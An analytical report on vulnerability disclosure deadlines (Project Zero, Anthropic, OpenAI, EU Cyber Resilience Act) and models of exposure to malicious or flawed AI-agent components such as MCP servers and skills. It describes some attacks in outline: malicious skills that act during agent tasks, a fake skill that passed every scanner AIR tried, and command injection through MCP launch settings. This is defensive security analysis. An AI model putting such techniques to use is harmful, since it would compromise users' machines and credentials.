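Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies'. Until November 2026, its *90+30 policy* gave a vendor 90 days to release a fix, and the team published the details 30 days after the release. Silvanovich (2026) announced a replacement policy on 13 November in *Policy and Disclosure*. The team now publishes the details a fixed number of days after it reports a flaw, whether or not a fix exists. A vendor can still ask for earlier publication.

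For flaws that vendors fix quickly, the new rule is at first more lenient than the old one. If a vendor fixed a flaw on day 20, the team used to publish it on day 50 but now publishes it on day 90. If the fix comes on day 83, publication moves from day 113 to day 90, which is 23 days sooner. With a deadline of X days, the new rule brings publication forward only for flaws fixed after day X − 30, which is day 60 under today's 90-day deadline. Once the deadline falls to 30 days, every flaw fixed after the day of the report will become public sooner than before.

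Project Zero also gives early notice that a flaw exists, a practice Willis (2025) announced as a trial in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, but gives no technical details. It was still adding entries to its *Reporting Transparency* page in November 2026. One entry lists only a flaw in Apple's "macOS Frameworks", reported on 30 October and due to be published by 28 January.

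Willis wanted to reach companies that build on someone else's code. They often have to add a supplier's fix to their own products before users can install it, and with early notice they know to expect the fix. Developers of MCP servers are in the same position when a flaw appears in an official MCP toolkit.

Early notice is riskier for a small component than for a large product. Willis argues that naming a product doesn't help attackers much, which is plausible for an operating system with millions of lines of code. But an MCP server may have only a few hundred lines and one tool that runs commands, so an attacker with an AI model who learns that it has a flaw knows almost exactly where to look. For such components, it would be safer to name only the toolkit or to wait for the fix before giving notice.

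#### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's disclosure deadlines for reports sent on or after 1 January 2027. A maintainer who receives a critical report that day has until 31 January, but would have had until 31 March if it had arrived a day earlier.

The full policy, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, allows a 14-day extension if the maintainer is making progress and asks for one. After a fix is available, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. The new deadlines do not apply to findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from the company's automatic scanning service for open-source projects.

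Anthropic has not always kept to its 90-day disclosure deadline. Nearly three weeks after Anthropic launched its public dashboard of findings, VulnCheck noted that ten flaws had passed the deadline without publication and that 168 more would reach it within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some severe flaws were overdue and gave their maintainers another 30 days. An unenforced deadline puts little pressure on maintainers, but because most of the flaws Anthropic has reported are still unfixed, strict enforcement would publish many that attackers could use.

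OpenAI doesn't commit to a publication date and normally publishes only with the maintainer's consent. It reserves the right to publish without consent if, for example, attackers are exploiting the flaw, the maintainer can't be reached or the maintainer hasn't acted diligently. This is more flexible than a fixed deadline, but maintainers don't know in advance how much time they have, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has waited too long.

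#### Who gets advance notice

In October 2026, OpenAI proposed a five-stage procedure for critical flaws in software that many other products depend on, after a two-month effort to fix two flaws in the programming language PHP (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). Maintainers and researchers would first confirm the flaw and build a fix, using AI models to look for ways around it. They would then tell a few organisations that need time to prepare, then governments, and later a wider circle of distributors and operators. After the release, they would publish guidance and help people install the fix. Maintainers would decide who hears early, based on each organisation's protective role, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret.

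Project Zero (2019) is much more reluctant to share and declines such requests by default, because it has seen early sharing lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent choices about whom to include. The risk of a leak grows quickly with the size of the group. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking a flaw, the chance of a leak is about 5% for a group of five and about 40% for a group of 50.

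There is rarely anyone besides the maintainer to notify before a flaw in a single MCP server or skill is made public. When the flaw is in a toolkit, telling the makers of the most widely used servers and clients in advance would protect many users at small risk, but nobody can tell thousands of hobby developers in confidence.

### Arguments about the length of the deadline

The oldest argument for disclosure deadlines is that vendors fix flaws slowly without them. Project Zero's researchers had previously let vendors set the disclosure date, and many fixes took more than six months. After the team introduced deadlines, one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

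The newer argument is that a private report protects users only until an attacker finds the same flaw. Anthropic says it is seeing flaws rediscovered more often as models improve. For example, the security company Calif found one of the two PHP flaws with an OpenAI model, and another company, Wiz, independently found both. Neither was an attacker, but attackers can use similar tools.

Vendors consulted by Project Zero objected to a sudden cut in disclosure deadlines. They said that unfixed flaws would become public while vendors were still improving their procedures, and that staff might fix a minor flaw with a deadline before a serious one that had none. Some vendors might also stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. Silvanovich's gradual schedule is a response to these concerns. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* similarly defends 45 days as already tough for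 a large organisation, and allows longer for flaws that require a change to a standard.

A made-up example shows how to weigh these arguments. Suppose vendors would take 180 days to fix each of 100 flaws if nobody pressed them. Under a 90-day deadline, they fix 95 on day 90 and the other five on day 104. The deadline cuts the total time that flaws spend unfixed in secret from 18,000 days to 9,000, but adds 70 days unfixed in public. It is worthwhile unless a day unfixed in public is more than about 130 times as dangerous as a day unfixed in secret.

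Suppose a 30-day deadline leads vendors to fix 60 flaws on day 30 and 40 on day 60. Secret days fall by a further 6,000, but public days rise from 70 to 1,200. The shorter deadline is worthwhile only if a public day is less than about five times as dangerous as a secret one.

AI helps attackers find secret flaws and exploit published ones, so it makes an unfixed flaw more dangerous both before and after disclosure. Faster AI is therefore not enough to justify a shorter disclosure deadline. Much depends on how many maintainers would miss a shorter deadline.

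Vendors that receive Project Zero's reports have mostly met its deadlines. Between February 2015 and July 2025, they fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during a 14-day grace period. The other 60 (3%) became public without a fix. The new policy has no grace period. At the same pace, 298 flaws (15%) would have become public unfixed under it, although some vendors would probably have worked faster if they had known they had no extra time.

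Small MCP projects would do worse, since the records of flaws in MCP servers suggested an average of about 64 days from public report to fix. The last column of the table assumes that developers fix privately reported flaws at a constant rate matching that average. The middle columns show the chance that an attacker finds a given flaw before the deadline, for two invented daily rates of discovery.

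| Deadline | Found by an attacker, at 0.1% a day | Found by an attacker, at 1% a day | MCP flaws still unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3% | 26% | 63% |
| 45 days | 4% | 36% | 50% |
| 60 days | 6% | 45% | 39% |
| 90 days | 9% | 60% | 25% |

Nobody has measured the daily rate of rediscovery for flaws in agent components. If it is near 0.1%, a 30-day deadline would make many unfixed flaws public while preventing very few secret discoveries. At 1%, the case for the deadline is much stronger, particularly if it also makes developers fix flaws faster.

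Project Zero's argument that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers applies poorly to MCP servers. Project Zero reasons that each flaw is usually only one step in a longer attack that takes great skill to complete. But about half of the flaws that Shi and colleagues collected were command injections, which may need no further steps. Project Zero itself says that opportunistic attackers wait for flaws that are easy to exploit.

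Disclosure policies also differ on whether severity should affect deadlines. Silvanovich argues that it shouldn't, because attackers are no more likely to discover a serious flaw than a minor one. Anthropic gives maintainers 15 fewer days for serious flaws. The two policies suit different situations. Project Zero reports only flaws with substantial impact, so it has little need to rank them by severity. A volunteer who receives 20 reports of mixed quality needs to know which to fix first, and a serious flaw does more damage if an attacker finds it.

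### How fast attackers act

In March 2026 attackers reportedly began exploiting a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI agents, within about a day of the flaw's publication (CVE-2026-33017). Few users can update that quickly. In the study of 8.4 million computers cited earlier, half of those with silent automatic updates had a fix after 27 days. If a constant share of the remaining computers updated each day, only 2.5% had the fix after one day and 12% after five.

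Langflow is a single case, and it is widely used software that attackers can often reach over the internet. A skill with 50 users would probably attract less attention. Lbath and colleagues also found a short interval, a median of two to five days between a flaw's CVE entry and its listing as exploited, but this covers only the small minority of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

Silvanovich treats the time from a fix to exploitation of the flaw as zero, though she calls this an imperfect model. She considers a waiting period after the fix meaningless because attackers can use AI to compare the old and new code. Lbath and colleagues found no sign in records up to October 2026 that exploitation had sped up. One possible reason is that listings lag behind attacks and miss many of them. Another is that attackers can work this fast but seldom bother. For any server open to the internet,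 a maintainer should plan for exploitation as soon as a fix is released, because an attack takes almost no effort to try.

If attacks can begin within a day, an advisory has to give users a faster way to protect themselves than installing an update. They can often disconnect a server or turn off one tool and keep the rest of the agent running, so the advisory should name the affected tool, explain how to disable it and list the credentials it could reach.

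### Reporting duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

All the deadlines above are voluntary. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of hardware and software sold in the EU, adds binding ones. Its reporting duties, which have applied since 11 September 2026, begin when a manufacturer learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product or that a severe incident has affected the product's security.

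| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the 72-hour notification |

The manufacturer files these reports through a shared platform that sends them to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. A company that learns of an attack at 9:00 on a Monday must send the early warning by 9:00 on Tuesday and the notification by 9:00 on Thursday. If it releases a fix 20 days after learning of the attack, the final report is due by day 34.

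The reporting duties do not cover flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, so most flaws in this kind of software would go unreported. The duties can cover an attack on an honest developer's release process, because an incident that puts malicious code into a product counts as severe, but the author of a deliberately malicious skill will not report it.

A manufacturer is a company or person who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The product can be free of charge, as long as its supply is part of a commercial activity. For agent components, this has the following results:

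- A hobbyist who publishes a free skill and earns nothing from it generally owes no reports.
- A company that supplies an MCP server as part of its business generally does, even if the server is free and open source.
- A foundation or similar organisation that provides lasting support for open-source software meant for commercial use has lighter duties. It has to report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development.
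- A registry does not become a supplier of other people's components merely by hosting them.

Hosted tools are the least clear case. The Act covers remote processing if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the product's manufacturer designed it or is responsible for it. An agent maker's remote server may meet this test. An independent server that a user connects by entering an address usually looks more like a service, which the Act doesn't cover. Large operators of such servers may still have duties under other EU law.

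Even where the Act applies, it has limited effect on small developers, because regulators cannot fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline, nor can they fine open-source foundations of the kind described above. The Act's longer-term effect may come from a separate requirement for manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy, which takes effect with the rest of the Act in December 2027, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*. Finders would then at least know how to report a flaw in a commercial component.

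### Where agent components do not fit the rules

#### No contact address

Padilla found no standard reporting channel for MCP servers in July 2026. When a project has no security policy, GitHub advises someone who finds a flaw to open a public issue that asks for a private contact and doesn't mention the flaw. For an npm package, they can also look up the maintainers' contact details with one command.

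If nobody answers, the finder can ask a coordinator for help. Under the model policy of OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, a project has 21 days to respond. From January, Anthropic will aim to contact a coordinator after 15 days. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes planning publication 45 days after CERT/CC first tries to reach the vendor. If Anthropic passed on a critical flaw on day 15, those 45 days would end on day 60 at the earliest, a month after Anthropic's own deadline, so Anthropic and CERT/CC would have to agree on a date.

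Once a finder has good evidence that a project is abandoned, a long wait before disclosure makes little sense because no fix is coming. The finder should tell users to remove the component and should also tell the registry, even though the official MCP registry's moderation policy does not cover unintended flaws.

#### No identifier

A CVE identifier lets scanners and advisories refer to the same flaw. If no affected vendor can assign one, CERT/CC can do so in cases it coordinates. But many skills have no version numbers, and copies circulate under different names, so an identifier alone would not tell an owner which copies are affected. An advisory for a skill should give the repository, the range of commits and the fingerprints of the bad files, so that a program can check installed copies against them.

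OpenAI generally assigns CVE identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, but not to flaws on its servers. This is understandable, since users of a hosted tool have nothing to update, but they may still need to act. If a remote MCP server leaked access keys for two months, its users have to replace those keys after the repair, and a scanner that relies on CVE entries won't alert them.

The operator can repair a remote server without any visible change, so outsiders may find it hard to confirm that the repair worked. Project Zero has often had to exchange several messages with a vendor to settle whether a flaw was fixed, which is one reason its new deadline no longer depends on a fix. But the operator can publish the details on the day of the repair, without waiting for users to update. A good notice would state what data the flaw exposed and when the flaw began and ended, since users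 have no other way to learn these dates.

#### No agreement that there is a flaw

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the maintainer wants to fix the problem. If a vendor declines to fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details and its assessment of the vendor's answer. CERT/CC publishes statements from vendors who disagree with it. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer in disagreements about a flaw's severity, unless there is credible evidence of attacks.

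Anthropic was on the other side of such a dispute in April 2026, when the security company OX Security argued that MCP's design was flawed. A client starts a local MCP server by running a command from its settings. OX Security objected that the official toolkits would run any command they were given, even one that didn't start an MCP server. If a product let outsiders influence the settings, an attacker could use this to take over the machine. OX Security wanted Anthropic to restrict the mechanism in the toolkits to make every product built on them safer. Anthropic held that the behaviour was intended, because running a command is how a local server starts, and that developers who use the toolkits must control which commands reach them.

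The two sides largely agreed about what the software does but disagreed about who should prevent the harm. OX Security had a good practical point that some developers will always forget a check that each of them has to write. But a restriction in the toolkit would also have limits, because a list of permitted commands would probably have to include npx, which can download and run any package. Whichever side is right, a product that passes a stranger's text to this mechanism has its own flaw, and its developers needed a private report before the argument became public.

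The dispute also affects measurements of the exposure window. If the launch mechanism counts as one flaw in MCP, it was about 17 months old in April 2026 and its maintainer did not intend to fix it. If only carelessly built products count, each has its own start date and many may have been fixed within weeks. Researchers who measure fix times have to state which of these they counted.

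## Comparing the measures in one worked estimate

Earlier discovery, faster takedown, cooldowns and recalls each shorten a different part of the time a malicious component stays in use. This section compares them using a simple model. Two of the model's three inputs are invented, so the totals mean little in themselves. The ranking of the measures is more useful, provided it holds when the inputs change.

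### The model

Suppose a component turns malicious on day 0. After that, r people install it each day, the registry takes it down after R days, and the average copy stays in use for another m days. By the time of the takedown there are r × R copies. The oldest has been in use for R days and the newest for almost none, so the average is R/2 days. With the m days of clean-up added, the total is

exposure = rR²/2 + rRm install-days.

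R is based on the Paperclip skills of July 2026, which went unnoticed for 21 days and were removed within 12 hours of a report. Rounding the removal time up to one day gives R = 22. The other two values, r = 100 and m = 30, are illustrative. Each row of the table changes one thing, except the last, which combines two changes.

| Change | Install-days before takedown | Install-days after takedown | Total |
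|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24,200 | 66,000 | 90,200 |
| Instant takedown on discovery (R = 21) | 22,050 | 63,000 | 85,050 |
| Seven-day cooldown for all users | 11,250 | 45,000 | 56,250 |
| Discovery after 10 days (R = 11) | 6,050 | 33,000 | 39,050 |
| Recall (m = 2) | 24,200 | 4,400 | 28,600 |
| Discovery after 10 days, and recall | 6,050 | 2,200 | 8,250 |

Instant takedown reduces install-days by less than 6%, because the registry's operators in this example already acted quickly once they knew about the problem. Recall reduces install-days the most, by 68%, because nearly three quarters of them come after the takedown.

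The number of daily installs doesn't affect this ranking, since doubling r doubles every total, but the clean-up time does. If users removed their copies in 20 days on average without a recall, discovery after 10 days would save more than a recall that cuts the average to two days. Recall comes first in the table partly because m started at 30 days, and nobody has measured m for skills.

A cooldown removes a larger share of install-days the sooner a bad tool is discovered and taken down. A seven-day wait removes 38% of them if takedown comes on day 22, and 67% if it comes on day 11. If takedown comes within the seven days, the wait prevents every installation.

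### Counting victims instead of days

Install-days are a good measure of harm that builds up over time. A mail tool that secretly copies every message does about twice as much damage in twenty days as in ten. A program that steals passwords may do most of its damage in the first minute, so the number of installations is a better measure of its harm.

The two malicious LiteLLM versions of March 2026 differed in when their code ran. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* explains that version 1.82.8 contained a file that Python runs whenever it starts, including during installation. The code in version 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, so it did not harm developers who never used the proxy. Malicious skills usually resemble version 1.82.7. *MalSkillBench* points out that they tend to act while the agent is performing a task, whereas malicious packages usually run when someone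 installs or imports them.

The next table therefore counts victims in two ways. The first column assumes that every installation leads to a theft. The second assumes that each copy has about a 5% chance per day of running the harmful step, and that users remove copies at a constant rate after takedown.

| Change | Victims if theft happens at installation | Victims if theft happens during later use |
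|---|---|---|
| None | 2,200 | 1,670 |
| Instant takedown on discovery | 2,100 | 1,580 |
| Seven-day cooldown for all users | 1,500 | 1,080 |
| Discovery after 10 days | 1,100 | 760 |
| Recall | 2,200 | 990 |
| Discovery after 10 days, and recall | 1,100 | 330 |

Recall drops from first place to last when theft happens at installation, because it reaches each machine after the theft. Earlier discovery and cooldowns still help because they reduce the number of people who install the component. When the harmful step comes later, as it did with the Paperclip setup guide, a quick recall reaches many copies before that step runs, so it prevents more thefts than the cooldown but fewer than earlier discovery.

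The harm also depends on how long stolen credentials keep working before someone replaces them. If credentials are stolen at installation, the original formula gives the total number of days they work, in credential-days, with m now the average time from takedown to replacement. A recall that disables the component but leaves the old passwords in place for 30 days would not reduce this total. Replacing them within two days would cut it from 90,200 to 28,600 credential-days. How much harm that prevents depends on how quickly the attacker uses the credentials, which may take only minutes.

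### An unintended flaw

The same formula is misleading for an honest mistake, because most install-days pass without harm while no attacker knows about the flaw. On npm, the median time from the first vulnerable release to a fix was about 59 months, or 1,800 days. With R = 1,800, and r and m as before, the total is 167 million install-days. Of these, 97% come before the fix, so the formula makes earlier discovery look far more important than anything else.

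Attacks often start after a vulnerability is published. VulnCheck counted 495 vulnerabilities newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026. The earliest evidence of an attack dated from the day of publication or before for 23.43% of them, and from after publication for the rest. Some earlier attacks will have gone unnoticed, so the true share exploited before publication is probably higher. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

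Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Exploit Critical Langflow Bug in Just 20 Hours* describes how attackers built an exploit from the advisory alone, before anyone had published example code. Most disclosures don't lead to attacks. VulnCheck found that 126 of the flaws from Anthropic's Project Glasswing had become published CVE entries, and that attackers were confirmed to have used one of them.

For flaws, then, it makes sense to keep a separate count of the days when a copy is still vulnerable after the flaw becomes public. The table compares three release dates for the fix and two speeds of updating, assuming that 1,000 copies are in use and that users update at a constant rate.

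| Release of the fix | Public install-days if updating takes 40 days on average | If it takes 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days after disclosure | 104,000 | 69,000 |
| On the day of disclosure | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| 19 days before disclosure | 25,000 | 110 |

The 64-day figure is the estimate for MCP servers, 19 days is the npm median, and 40 days is close to the average for ordinary software that updates itself silently. Releasing the fix on the day of disclosure rather than 64 days later avoids 64,000 install-days of exposure, whether users update quickly or slowly. Releasing it another 19 days earlier removes nearly all the remaining exposure if users update quickly, but only about 40% of it if they update slowly.

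Slow updating seems to be normal. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which covers the Java registry Maven, found that projects usually don't update between a fix and its disclosure. They adopt the new version during routine updates, whenever those happen. Most of the delay comes before anyone has opened a request to update. Projects that let Dependabot propose each new version had the shortest delays, but few used it.

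A cooldown does not keep out such a flaw, and without an exception for security updates it would add 7,000 install-days to each figure in the first two rows. Finding the flaw earlier still helps because it removes years in which an attacker might find it first. But if the finder publishes before a fix is ready, attacks can also start earlier.

### Testing the assumptions

#### Existing users

The model counts only new installs. When an attacker takes over a component that people already use, automatic updates can deliver the malicious version to all of them within hours. FutureSearch found that 2,054 of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM (88%) had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions. The share of installs that fetched the newest version was lower, 40 to 50% according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), probably in part because of lockfiles. Malicious skill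 updates can spread the same way. Orca Security examined a skill platform whose update command can only update all installed skills at once.

Suppose 10,000 existing copies update on day 0. They add 10,000 × (R + m), or 520,000 install-days, nearly six times the original total. Discovery after 10 days reduces this to 410,000, and a recall reduces it to 240,000. Neither changes the number of victims if the theft happens at installation, because all 10,000 copies had the malicious code on the first day.

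A seven-day cooldown would only delay those 10,000 updates until day 7. The figure of 1,500 installations by new users is right only if the 700 people turned away in the first week never come back. If they all return on day 7, the cooldown prevents no installations, and the total falls by less than 3%, to 87,750 install-days.

The cooldown works much better when takedown is fast, as it usually is for popular packages. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites the September 2025 attack on chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages, which together have more than two billion downloads a week. The malicious versions were available for roughly two hours. For LiteLLM, FutureSearch gives 46 minutes and PyPI gives two and a half hours. For anyone who installed such a release, nearly all the exposure comes after takedown. With m = 30, the time before the LiteLLM takedown would account for about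 0.2% of the install-days.

#### Installs that speed up

Installs may not stay at 100 a day, because a popular component attracts more users. Zenity Labs' recorded counters for the Paperclip skills rose by about 7,800 a day before the skills became malicious on 11 July, and by about 75,000 a day afterwards. The counters don't reliably measure the number of users, but a rise like this is plausible for skills on a trending list.

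If daily installs start at zero and rise steadily, reaching the same total of 2,200 by day 22, most people install the component late. Discovery after 10 days then prevents three quarters of the installations instead of half and cuts the total from about 82,100 install-days to 18,500, slightly better than recall at 20,500. The cooldown cuts install-days by only 13%, because few people install during the week it blocks.

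#### Discovery that depends on users

So far the date of discovery has been fixed, regardless of how many people use the component. If discovery depends on users noticing problems, fewer users should mean later discovery. Suppose somebody notices the problem only after 2,100 installations. At 50 installs a day, this takes 42 days instead of 21. The number of victims is almost the same, at 2,150, but the exposure rises to 110,725 install-days because the early copies run for longer.

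Under this assumption, a cooldown that everyone uses is pointless, because it delays the first installation, the discovery and the takedown by a week and still leaves 2,200 victims. This is the extreme form of Paterson's free-rider objection. Brockmeier (2026), in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, reports William Woodruff's answer that security companies, maintainers and registry staff all have strong reasons to find malware before it reaches users. Woodruff also thinks universal adoption is unrealistic, because some people will always want the newest version.

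The evidence partly supports each side. LiteLLM's users sent PyPI 13 reports while the malicious versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times. But the malware in version 1.82.8 had a bug that made it start more and more copies of itself, and FutureSearch credits this bug with making the attack visible. Malware with less obvious symptoms can have many users and no reports. At LiteLLM's rate of about one report per 9,000 downloads, the credential-stealing PyPI package described by Toda and Mori should have drawn about four reports from its 37,100 downloads, but it went undiscovered for more than three and a half years.

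Scanners can fail too. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company AIR built a fake skill that only collected users' email addresses. It reached about 26,000 agents, and every scanner AIR tried marked it as safe. A cooldown gives little protection against a skill that neither users nor scanners flag.

Paterson's alternative, an upload queue at the registry, would not depend on each user's settings. With a fixed discovery date and no returning users, a seven-day queue gives the same 56,250 install-days as a cooldown used by everyone. The queue could also lead to earlier discovery, because Paterson wants the registry to notify maintainers when a release enters it. The real owner of a hijacked package would then have a week to object. A notice wouldn't help with the Paperclip skills, because their publisher was the attacker.

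#### Installs after takedown

The model also assumes that takedown ends new installs, which is true only if every source stops supplying the component. *Beyond Takedown* tested this for one campaign of malicious Go modules. In June 2025, 74 of them were already gone from GitHub, but Go's public download proxy still supplied all 74 a month later. If ten people a day kept installing the example component for 60 days after takedown, and each kept it for 30 days, they would add 600 victims and 18,000 install-days.

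### Figures to record

Organisations and registries could replace the invented inputs with measurements if they kept the right dates and counts.

| What to measure | An organisation should record | A registry should record |
|---|---|---|
| Installs (r) and existing users | When each machine received the bad version, and whether through a new install or an update | New installs and updates per version and day, with known automated downloads separate |
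| Discovery and takedown (R) | When the first alert came, what raised it, and when staff confirmed it | When the contents changed, and the times of the first report, confirmation and removal |
| Clean-up (m) | When each machine stopped loading the component, and when staff replaced its credentials and removed leftovers | When each mirror or proxy under its control stopped supplying the files |
| First harm | When the component first ran and, if logs show it, when the harmful step ran | Whether the harmful code runs at installation, on import or during a task |
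| Unintended flaws | When each machine received the fix, and whether updates were automatic | When the flaw entered, and the dates of the fix, the disclosure and the first known attack |

PyPI's report on LiteLLM is a good model for the second row. It lists the time from upload to first report and the time from report to quarantine separately, which shows that the two delays were about equally long. It gives the same breakdown for telnyx, another package the attackers altered.

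Such records are rare, so researchers have to piece them together. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) examined 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. The registries no longer supplied the files, so the researchers took the removal times from advisories and accounts written after the attacks, and marked the values they had to infer. *Beyond Takedown* proposes a machine-readable list of the path, version and time of every removal, which would also let owners search their machines for versions that are no longer publicly available.

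For the clean-up row, an organisation should keep the date for each machine, since an average hides the copies that last longest.

The Maven study's plan divides exposure to flaws into the time before a fix exists, the time before a project has automatic updating and the time before the project adopts the fix. An organisation can do the same for its own components. If most of the delay comes before a fix exists, the organisation needs a way to disable the affected tool in the meantime. If most comes afterwards, faster updating will help more.
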